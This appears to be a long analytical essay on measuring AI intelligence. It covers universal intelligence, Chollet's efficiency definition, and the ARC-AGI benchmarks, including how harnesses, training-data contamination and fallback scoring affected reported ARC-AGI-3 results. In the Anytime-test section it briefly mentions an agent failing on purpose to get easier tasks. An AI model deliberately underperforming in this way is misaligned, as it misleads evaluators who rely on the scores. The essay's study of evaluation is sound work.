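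In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of machine can distort a measure that Hutter had helped to create. They construct a weighting, corresponding to a legitimate choice of machine, that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment with two buttons. An agent that presses the left button first receives the maximum reward forever, while one that presses the right button first receives nothing. Every agent that starts with the left button therefore scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

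They also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, achieves the highest possible score on its own machine but scores close to the minimum on certain others.

The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when a program predicts a computable sequence. The program can correct itself because it gets feedback on every mistake, whereas an agent that acts learns only about the actions it tries. If the agent's machine assigns a high probability to disaster after any change of routine, the agent will keep to its routine and never learn that the probability was wrong.

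### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007. They proposed using only simple reference machines and expected that switching between these would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The example gives this some support, because an agent that succeeded in all three environments would score 0.160 on either machine and beat both A and B.

However, no agent has such a lead across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent, there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. The ranking therefore always depends partly on the weights. In practice, the objection matters most when agents have different strengths, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 do.

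Researchers have also struggled to define which machines are simple or natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can be translated to and from a trusted one by a short program, but someone has to choose the trusted machine. Requiring short translations may not exclude bad machines either. One of Leike and Hutter's machines needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, yet it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary routine unless AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so.

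In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness offered a more practical reply. They estimated universal intelligence by generating random programs, using each one as an environment, and averaging the agent's rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long, because these might never stop.

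Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They tested six agents, ranging from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. They used 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, they finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. The results stayed much the same after small changes to the machine, such as giving it more symbols. The code is open source, so others can repeat the experiment.

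BF was the first machine that Legg and Veness tried, which suggests that a machine need not be carefully chosen to produce sensible results. But they tested only BF, with slight alterations, and no other language. They also had no independent measure of the agents' intelligence, so "sensible" meant that the ranking matched their expectations.

Even with a perfect choice of machine, simple environments might count for too much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight. Many very simple environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish a highly intelligent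 agent from a random one.

### The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a practical intelligence test for any agent, whether a person, an ape or a program. They called it an "anytime" test because the evaluator can stop it at any point and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. The estimate becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

They replaced K with a computable measure that adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of turns. They also excluded environments in which the agent can reach a point where its actions no longer affect its rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every environment is balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected average reward of zero.

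The test adapts to the agent as follows:

1. It starts at complexity level 1 and allows one microsecond per environment.
2. The software picks an unused environment at the current level and records the agent's average reward when the time runs out.
3. It multiplies the level by 1 + r/2, where r is that average reward. At level 10, a reward of 0.4 raises the level to 12, and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8.
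4. It increases the time allowed by half and returns to step 2. The agent's score is the mean of its average rewards so far.

An agent might try to cheat by failing on purpose to get easier environments, but the negative rewards would lower its score.

The time allowed for each environment passes one second after 35 environments, about three seconds into the test. A person can do almost nothing before then and scores a string of zeros. These zeros lower the final score a lot in a short test but very little in a long one, so speed matters more in short tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give a version that counts turns instead of seconds, for evaluators who want to ignore speed.

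The procedure is precise enough for others to program, but they would first have to choose a reference machine or a class of environments. Two teams that made different choices could rank the same agents differently. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the choice to matter less as the test gets longer.

### People against a simple learning program

Both designers also helped try out a simplified version on people. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested 20 students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50, against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

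Each participant did seven exercises. Each exercise used a set of connected cells, from three in the first to nine in the last, and lasted 20 to 80 moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. Both appeared on screen as neutral symbols, so people had to work out which was which. The Q-learning algorithm did the same 20 sets of exercises but received the information as data instead of coloured squares.

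| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (random play: 0) | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.444 | −0.257 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), but with only 20 people, this does not show that the two were equal. The published statistics imply a 95% range for Q-learning's lead of roughly −0.05 to 0.09, so people may have been slightly better or somewhat worse. The negative correlations are more encouraging for the theory, because they show that both people and Q-learning did worse when the patterns were more complex. The team estimated each pattern's complexity by compressing it with standard software and measuring the length of the result.

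Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the similar scores of Q-learning and university staff as evidence against their own test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to measure the real difference between the two.

The people in the trial could also hold a conversation, plan a holiday or learn to drive, while the program could do none of these things. A measure of general ability should reflect that difference, even if a narrow test of pattern-finding need not. This argument does not assume that people must outscore every program. Legg and Hutter had themselves suggested that humans might not have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

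The exercises gave people little chance to use their other abilities. Good and Evil repeated their moves regardless of what the participant did, and knowledge from outside the test was useless. Legg and Veness suspected that the randomly generated patterns suited algorithms better than people. The team had also tuned Q-learning in advance by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments. Longer exercises might not have given people an advantage, since Q-learning needs many moves to learn well.

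Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mostly blamed the weighting by simplicity, which makes very simple patterns common and almost excludes rich interaction. They recommended environments that react to the agent, involve other agents and let knowledge accumulate across tasks. Such environments would make the test more realistic, but its designers would have to choose which kinds of knowledge and social skill to include, a choice Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

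The trial is weaker evidence against the full Anytime test, because the simplified version did not adapt to the participant or take speed into account. It also used a much narrower range of environments than the theory requires.

### Bennett's artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University argues in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) that the problem with reference machines comes from treating intelligence as a property of software alone. Whether a program succeeds depends on the software, the hardware that runs it and the world in which someone judges the result. The same program may control a robot well on a fast computer and crash it on a slow one. Bennett therefore wants to assess the whole system. He makes the same criticism of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

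Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, including computing power, memory and energy, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to choose its priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, and learn about cause and effect. It would also have to balance gathering knowledge against using it.

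Legg and Hutter had considered resource limits but left them out of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They value efficiency as a separate property. Their formula favours agents that learn quickly from experience, but it does not count the computing or energy they use. Bennett could reply that a scientist with unlimited time and equipment would hardly need to be clever, since they could succeed by trying everything.

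Under Bennett's rule, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more besides. The rule uses no weights, so changing the reference machine cannot reverse a ranking. But it cannot rank two systems if each can do something the other can't. In the example with three environments, A succeeds only in the first and B only in the other two, so neither counts as more adaptable. Most pairs of real systems would probably go unranked for the same reason.

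A test based on Bennett's definition would measure the range of tasks a system can learn and the data and energy it needs to learn them. Bennett does not specify the tasks, the resource limits or how to measure a human scientist for comparison, so there is no result to reproduce. The list of tasks would be long, since *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI scientist as a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its theories. According to the paper, people are still better at several parts of this work, including the practical know-how of experiments and recognizing which questions are important.

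Bennett's evidence concerns how a learner should choose among rules that fit the data. Legg and Hutter's approach favours the simplest rule, whereas Bennett favours the "weakest", the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still fitting the data. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of successful generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest.

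*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves that weaker rules are more likely to generalize. Suppose there are three possible outputs that the learner has not yet seen, and any of their 2³ = 8 combinations may turn out to be correct. A rule that allows two of the outputs covers four combinations, so its chance of success is one half. A rule that allows only one output covers two, so its chance is one quarter.

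The proof assumes that all eight combinations are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, a stricter rule may do better, so Bennett's approach also depends on an assumption about which worlds to expect. Neither the proof nor the experiments test whether an artificial scientist is a good definition of AGI. Evidence that systems that prefer weak rules are also better at science would support the definition more directly.

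Bennett also predicted in 2025 that large models trained on huge amounts of data would always struggle with novelty. GPT-6 Astra has since helped solve open problems in mathematics, which counts against that prediction. Such models may still learn inefficiently, needing vast amounts of data and energy before they can produce anything new.

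## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

Two systems can play a game equally well even if one has practised for an hour and the other for a thousand years. A test of skill would give them the same score, although the first is clearly the better learner. To capture this difference, François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. The paper introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions of the test and runs competitions on them.

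### Buying skill

If a person plays chess well, we can assume they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it using abilities that would help with other things too. We can't assume the same about a chess program such as Deep Blue, because its developers built the chess knowledge into it.

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A program could store millions of game situations, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would fail as soon as the rules changed. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game,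 with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

A fair test needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise a developer could solve the tasks and write the solutions into the program, and the test would measure the developer's intelligence.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all agents on one universal scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialized too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that tests of general AI should use tasks that matter to people and compare the results with human ones.

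### The formal definition

Leaving out some details, Chollet's measure is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is how well the system performs once it has learned. The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task well enough and expresses each term as a share of its length:

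- **Priors** are the share that the system already has when it starts the task.
- **Experience** is the share that it could get from relevant, new information during training, added up step by step.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share still missing if one has the initial system and the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. The quick learner takes in another 300 bits the first time it sees them, so its experience is 0.3. The slow learner has to see the same 300 bits twice, and its experience is 0.6 because they were still new to it the second time. If both reach the same skill and the generalization difficulty is 0.5, the quick learner gets 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow learner gets 0.5/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625, before multiplying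 by skill and value.

Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score under this formula. Everything a language model learns in training counts as priors, because training happens before the model sees the task. Practice on a million similar puzzles would lower its score on a grid puzzle, but knowing the history of France would not.

Generalization difficulty is relevant to the earlier argument about Occam's razor. Chollet describes a program that must label points on a line. In training, it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet infers that preparing for unknown situations takes more than the simplest rule that fits past data. The example proves only that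 the simplest rule can fail, since it would have been right if −0.1 had been "false".

Chollet's measure can't be calculated exactly, for the same reason that universal intelligence can't. He offers it as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. For example, an experienced doctor who recognizes a rare disease at a glance is using a skill she learned decades ago. Most people would probably call that skill intelligent, although Chollet would consider it a product of her intelligence.

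### A puzzle with a red shape and a blue shape

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles, of which 400 are for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 are private. Each puzzle has about three demonstrations, each with an input grid and an output grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

In one puzzle, each demonstration has an input grid with a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the output grid, the blue shape is where it was, and the red one has moved towards it until the two touch. "Move the red shape three squares down" might fit one demonstration, but "move the red shape until it touches the blue one" fits them all. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output from scratch, including choosing its size. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Test-takers originally had three attempts and now have two.

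The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Chollet wanted them to require only "Core Knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people have from a very early age. If everyone who takes the test has this knowledge and nobody has other relevant knowledge, priors are equal and the test doesn't have to measure them. Similarly, everyone sees the same few demonstrations. The table shows how much of the definition is covered by these puzzles and by ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead.

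| Part of the definition | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Share of puzzles solved | Levels completed |
| Experience | The same few demonstrations for everyone | Number of moves |
| Priors | Assumed equal | Assumed equal |
| Generalization difficulty | No measure | No measure |
| Value | Equal for all puzzles | Higher for later levels |

The assumption about priors is the weak point, because it fails for any system that has practised on similar puzzles. The tests also leave out computing power, time, energy and risk, which Chollet omitted from the definition but suggested others could add.

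Chollet also acknowledged he had not shown that scores on the test predicted performance on anything else, and he called his hopes for what a human-level solver could do "highly speculative".

### How versions 1 and 2 fell

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for an unusually long time for a benchmark. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models kept improving on other benchmarks but did poorly on this one. In 2024, a system scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem in many written steps, then made rapid progress.

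The Foundation regards this as evidence of the test's predictive power, since the test detected a new kind of reasoning shortly before AI coding tools became widely useful. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single event, which the Foundation interpreted afterwards.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24.03% on the private set. Commercial models improved quickly too. By late December, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

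In December 2026 the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winning programs run without internet access. They are open source, so other people can inspect them and run them on the public puzzles, but only the Foundation can check a score on the private ones.

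The meaning of a top system's score depends partly on how the system works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system uses an open language model to run several agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent then revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than a single idea. By Chollet's reasoning, the developer deserves some of the credit for such a score.

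Systems that learn from very little data do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and it scored 44% on the public evaluation set of the first version. Another small model, CompressARC, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data and solves about 20%. Vakde argues that the benchmark is not yet saturated as a test of data efficiency. That seems right, and data efficiency is closer than the headline score to what Chollet set out to measure. But part of the gap comes from differences in size and computing power, so not all of it reflects skill gained from data.

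### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The Foundation has more direct evidence that training had covered the format. ARC puzzles are grids of numbers that ARC displays as colours, with 3 shown as green and 6 as magenta. The Foundation's test prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were well represented in the model's training.

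A developer could generate enough practice puzzles to cover the test's format very thoroughly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, one from the private test set will probably resemble some that the model has practised on. The 2025 competition winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles. In 2019, Chollet had tried to choose tasks that would be hard to generate this way.

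The colour code is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles, which isn't surprising, since hundreds have been online since 2019. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, or that knowing the colours helped it solve any. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the coverage was deliberate or how much it raised scores. Researchers could test its effect on scores by renumbering the colours, presenting the grids in an unfamiliar layout and measuring how far scores fall. A large drop would suggest that the model relied on practice with the format.

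### ARC-AGI-3's unexplained games

In March 2026 the Foundation replaced the puzzles with games that have no instructions, so players have to work out what the keys do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. For example, a player might press a key, see a block move, and only later discover that the level ends when the block reaches a certain corner.

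The player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. As in the earlier versions, designers had to avoid language and cultural symbols, such as green for "go".

The Foundation also tried to make every game different. Its designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

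There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for the competition. The other half are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that these games will leak. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practising on the public set helps less. Scores on the public set mean little because the Foundation has released a program that gets 100% on it by replaying human moves.

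To set the human standard, the Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and a game could be included only if at least two of them finished every level. Testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many moves they took and uses the middle one as the baseline, h. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. If an agent completes the level in a moves, its level score is

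S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 0.5² = 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent on a level after five times the baseline number of moves, when it could score at most 4%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent completes four of the five levels, and the human baseline divided by the agent's moves is 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5:

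| Level | Weight | h/a | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4.42, so the agent's score for the game is 4.42/15, or about 29%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. This prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the easy ones. The overall score is the average over all games.

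In the printed formula, the cap of 1.15 applies before squaring, so the highest possible level score is 1.15², or about 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference doesn't affect an agent that is slower than people, but it could change a strong agent's score. If an agent completed all five levels, with a ratio of 0.8 on the first four and 1.5 on the last, it would get about 87% under the formula and 81% under the text. Anyone trying to reproduce a score would need to know which rule the Foundation's software uses. The number of levels is also inconsistent, since the paper's design rules require at least six per game but its scoring is based on five.

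### Coloured grids and human vision

Some people may object that a test of general intelligence shouldn't depend so heavily on coloured grids. People easily see shapes and movement, while a language model may receive each frame as a list of 4,096 numbers. Chollet himself observed that people are excellent at two-dimensional puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones and almost unable to solve four-dimensional ones. The format therefore suits people, and a low AI score may partly reflect trouble seeing the grids rather than learning.

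The Foundation replies that models can handle the format. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when it used software built by researchers at Duke University. But that software let the model analyse past frames with code, which may have helped it get around a weakness in perception. The result shows that the format isn't an absolute barrier, but it could still be a handicap.

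Grids also cover only a small part of what people learn. They don't test how well a system learns a language or learns to calm an upset customer, for example. Chollet excludes such tasks because they require knowledge that people and machines have in very different amounts. Keeping priors equal in this way means that the test provides little evidence about learning in most of the areas people care about. Evidence that RHAE predicts how fast an agent learns an unfamiliar job would help to answer this objection, but the Foundation has not published any.

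### Who sets the human baseline

Ten people are too few to show that a game is easy. If only one person in five could finish a game, there would still be a 62% chance that at least two out of ten testers would finish it. The recorded data include even fewer attempts per game, about seven on average (2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games), possibly in part because the Foundation counted only attempts of more than 30 moves and excluded people who made little effort.

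The Foundation points out that six or more people finished many of the games. An overall score also averages over 55 games, so baselines that are too strict in some games and too lenient in others should largely cancel out. But leaving out people who gave up skews the baseline in the same direction in every game, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

Suppose five of ten testers complete a level, in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60 moves, and the baseline is 30. If we score all ten as though they were AI agents, with zero for those who didn't finish, their average is 40% or 43%, depending on which cap applies. People can solve every game in the sense that at least two testers solved each one, but this doesn't imply that a typical person would score 100%.

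This makes the test demanding, which is reasonable if the question is whether AI can learn whatever people can. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the people who finished show what is humanly possible. But an AI that scores 60% may still do better than the average person. The Foundation could settle this by publishing the average score of all its testers, including those who gave up.

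### Moves count, computation doesn't

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. If an agent wrote its own simulation of a level, tried thousands of plans in it and then made ten perfect moves, RHAE would count only those ten moves. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% in September 2026 cost $26,000 to obtain, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People's thinking between moves isn't counted either, but the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes at most.

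One argument for counting moves anyway is that a wrong move in the real world can break something or waste a day, while thinking often takes little time. Counting moves also allows people and machines to be compared directly, although they have no common unit of thought. The Foundation shows cost separately, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots it against the score. Cost is a rough substitute for computation, because it also falls when a developer cuts its prices.

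Neither figure includes what the system learned before the test. Under Chollet's definition, an agent that had practised on thousands of similar games would score lower for the same number of moves, because its priors would be high. RHAE would give it a higher score, because practice reduces the number of moves it needs. This departs from the definition more seriously than ignoring computation does. New private games limit the problem only while they remain different from anything developers can generate.

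### A target that moves

Each time AI has mastered a version of the test, the Foundation has made a harder one. Critics could say that no system will ever pass, because the designers will always find something else that AI does badly. Scores also can't be compared directly across versions, so a model that scores 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and 60% on ARC-AGI-3 has not become less intelligent.

Chollet and colleagues treat the changes as part of the method. In their view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the process an end point, at least in principle. It also means that passing any one version doesn't prove that a system is AGI, though failing one is evidence that it isn't. But whether anyone can create such tasks depends on who is trying and for how long, and a small team could run out of ideas while AI still had weaknesses.

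ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, may further weaken this reasoning. Faisal reports that it will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. Ordinary people often solve unfamiliar puzzles, but far fewer invent something new on demand. If most human testers also fail the tasks, an AI's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability most people have.

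## How the test setup changed ARC-AGI-3 scores

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to learn each game's rules from the results of earlier moves, so the score depends on what the player can remember. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, but a language model has only what the harness sends back to it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 games in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

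### Scores from March to November

The table gives the main results of 2026. The semi-private games are the 55 secret ones on which the Foundation tests commercial models.

| Month | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
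| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Semi-private | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | Semi-private | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | Semi-private | 100% |

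Claude Opus 4.6 had the best of the four scores that *ARC-AGI-3* reported for the test's release. Progress was slow at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%. In the thread announcing this score, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation also reworded its official prompt to explicitly invite models to pass information to their next turn. Even the official setup therefore changed slightly between March and July.

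The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry without naming the harness. They are probably Provider Adapter scores, because GPT-6's listed 99.95% fits that harness and not the Standard one. But GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column came from the official harness, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.81%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) comes from the models. The GPT-6.2 entry also covers two models, Astra and Sol, without specifying which scored 100%.

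### Playing without a memory

OpenAI wondered why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they answer. The harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. If Sol guessed on move 10 that blocks stop at walls, and planned to test the guess over the next two moves, then on move 11 it would see which key it had pressed. But unless it had put the guess in its note, it would have to work everything out again.

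The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 frames at most. In a long game, Sol would no longer have access to the early levels, which teach the basic rules.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning from move to move and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes the history when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

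The score squares a player's efficiency, so it can triple without the number of moves falling to a third. If Sol had completed every level both times, with the same efficiency on every level within each run, its moves would have fallen from about 2.7 times the human baseline to 1.6 times. Part of the actual gain came from completing more levels. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

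On the same games, the harness raised Sol's score by a factor of about three. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) put the factor at about five because it compared the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from a different set of games.

OpenAI also estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. This supports the suspicion that a baseline drawn only from people who finished a level is well above typical performance. If the estimate is right, Sol with its memory restored was about ten points behind an average person, although it was more than 60 points behind "human" performance on the official scale.

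### Harnesses that write down the rules

Memory settings leave it to the model to organize what it has learned. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every earlier move through the program and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
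3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches its goal. These simulated moves don't count towards the score.
4. The harness plays the moves in the real game one at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction.

In one level, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness stopped there, so the model could add the missing rule before wasting more moves.

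On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and 99.2% in the Schema harness. To see which parts of Schema mattered, the team ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines and removed one part at a time. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of code, and to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped after a wrong prediction.

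In an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 98.98% using a fallback rule. Opus 4.8 played each game first. If it scored below 80, Fable 5 played the same game and the team kept the higher score.

A rule like this raises the expected score even if the second player is no better than the first. For example, a model that scores 60 or 90 on a game with equal probability averages 75. If it gets another try after each 60, and the better result counts, it averages 82.5. The human baselines allowed no second try. Zeng and colleagues stated the rule openly, and their later paper reports the models separately. Fable 5 reached 99% without the rule, but Opus 4.8 scored only 86.1% alone.

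NVIDIA reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the official result in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which came from the semi-private games. The Foundation ran that test at high effort because it had no time to test the maximum setting. The 100% came from the 183 levels of the public games. NVIDIA's two scores therefore come from different games as well as different harnesses, so the gap cannot be credited to AVO alone.

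VISTA, another harness for the same model, is a closer comparison. According to news.baeke.info (2026), both systems completed all 183 levels, AVO in 6,624 moves and VISTA in 7,542. NVIDIA cautions that even this comparison is not controlled, because the systems differ in several other ways.

Opus 5 may also have seen the public games in training. They came out in March 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May. This possibility makes a perfect score on these games weaker evidence of learning from scratch than a perfect score on hidden games would be.

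A player can also get help from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won every public level. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, then scored 96.42% using manuals written by GPT-5.6. Passing on knowledge like this is useful, but a player with a manual is no longer exploring an unfamiliar game. An official scorecard can confirm the player's moves, but not how the player came up with them.

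### The argument over harnesses

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation excluded results obtained with specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard because it held that a model should face the games as a person does on a first visit to the testing centre, without a briefing on strategy.

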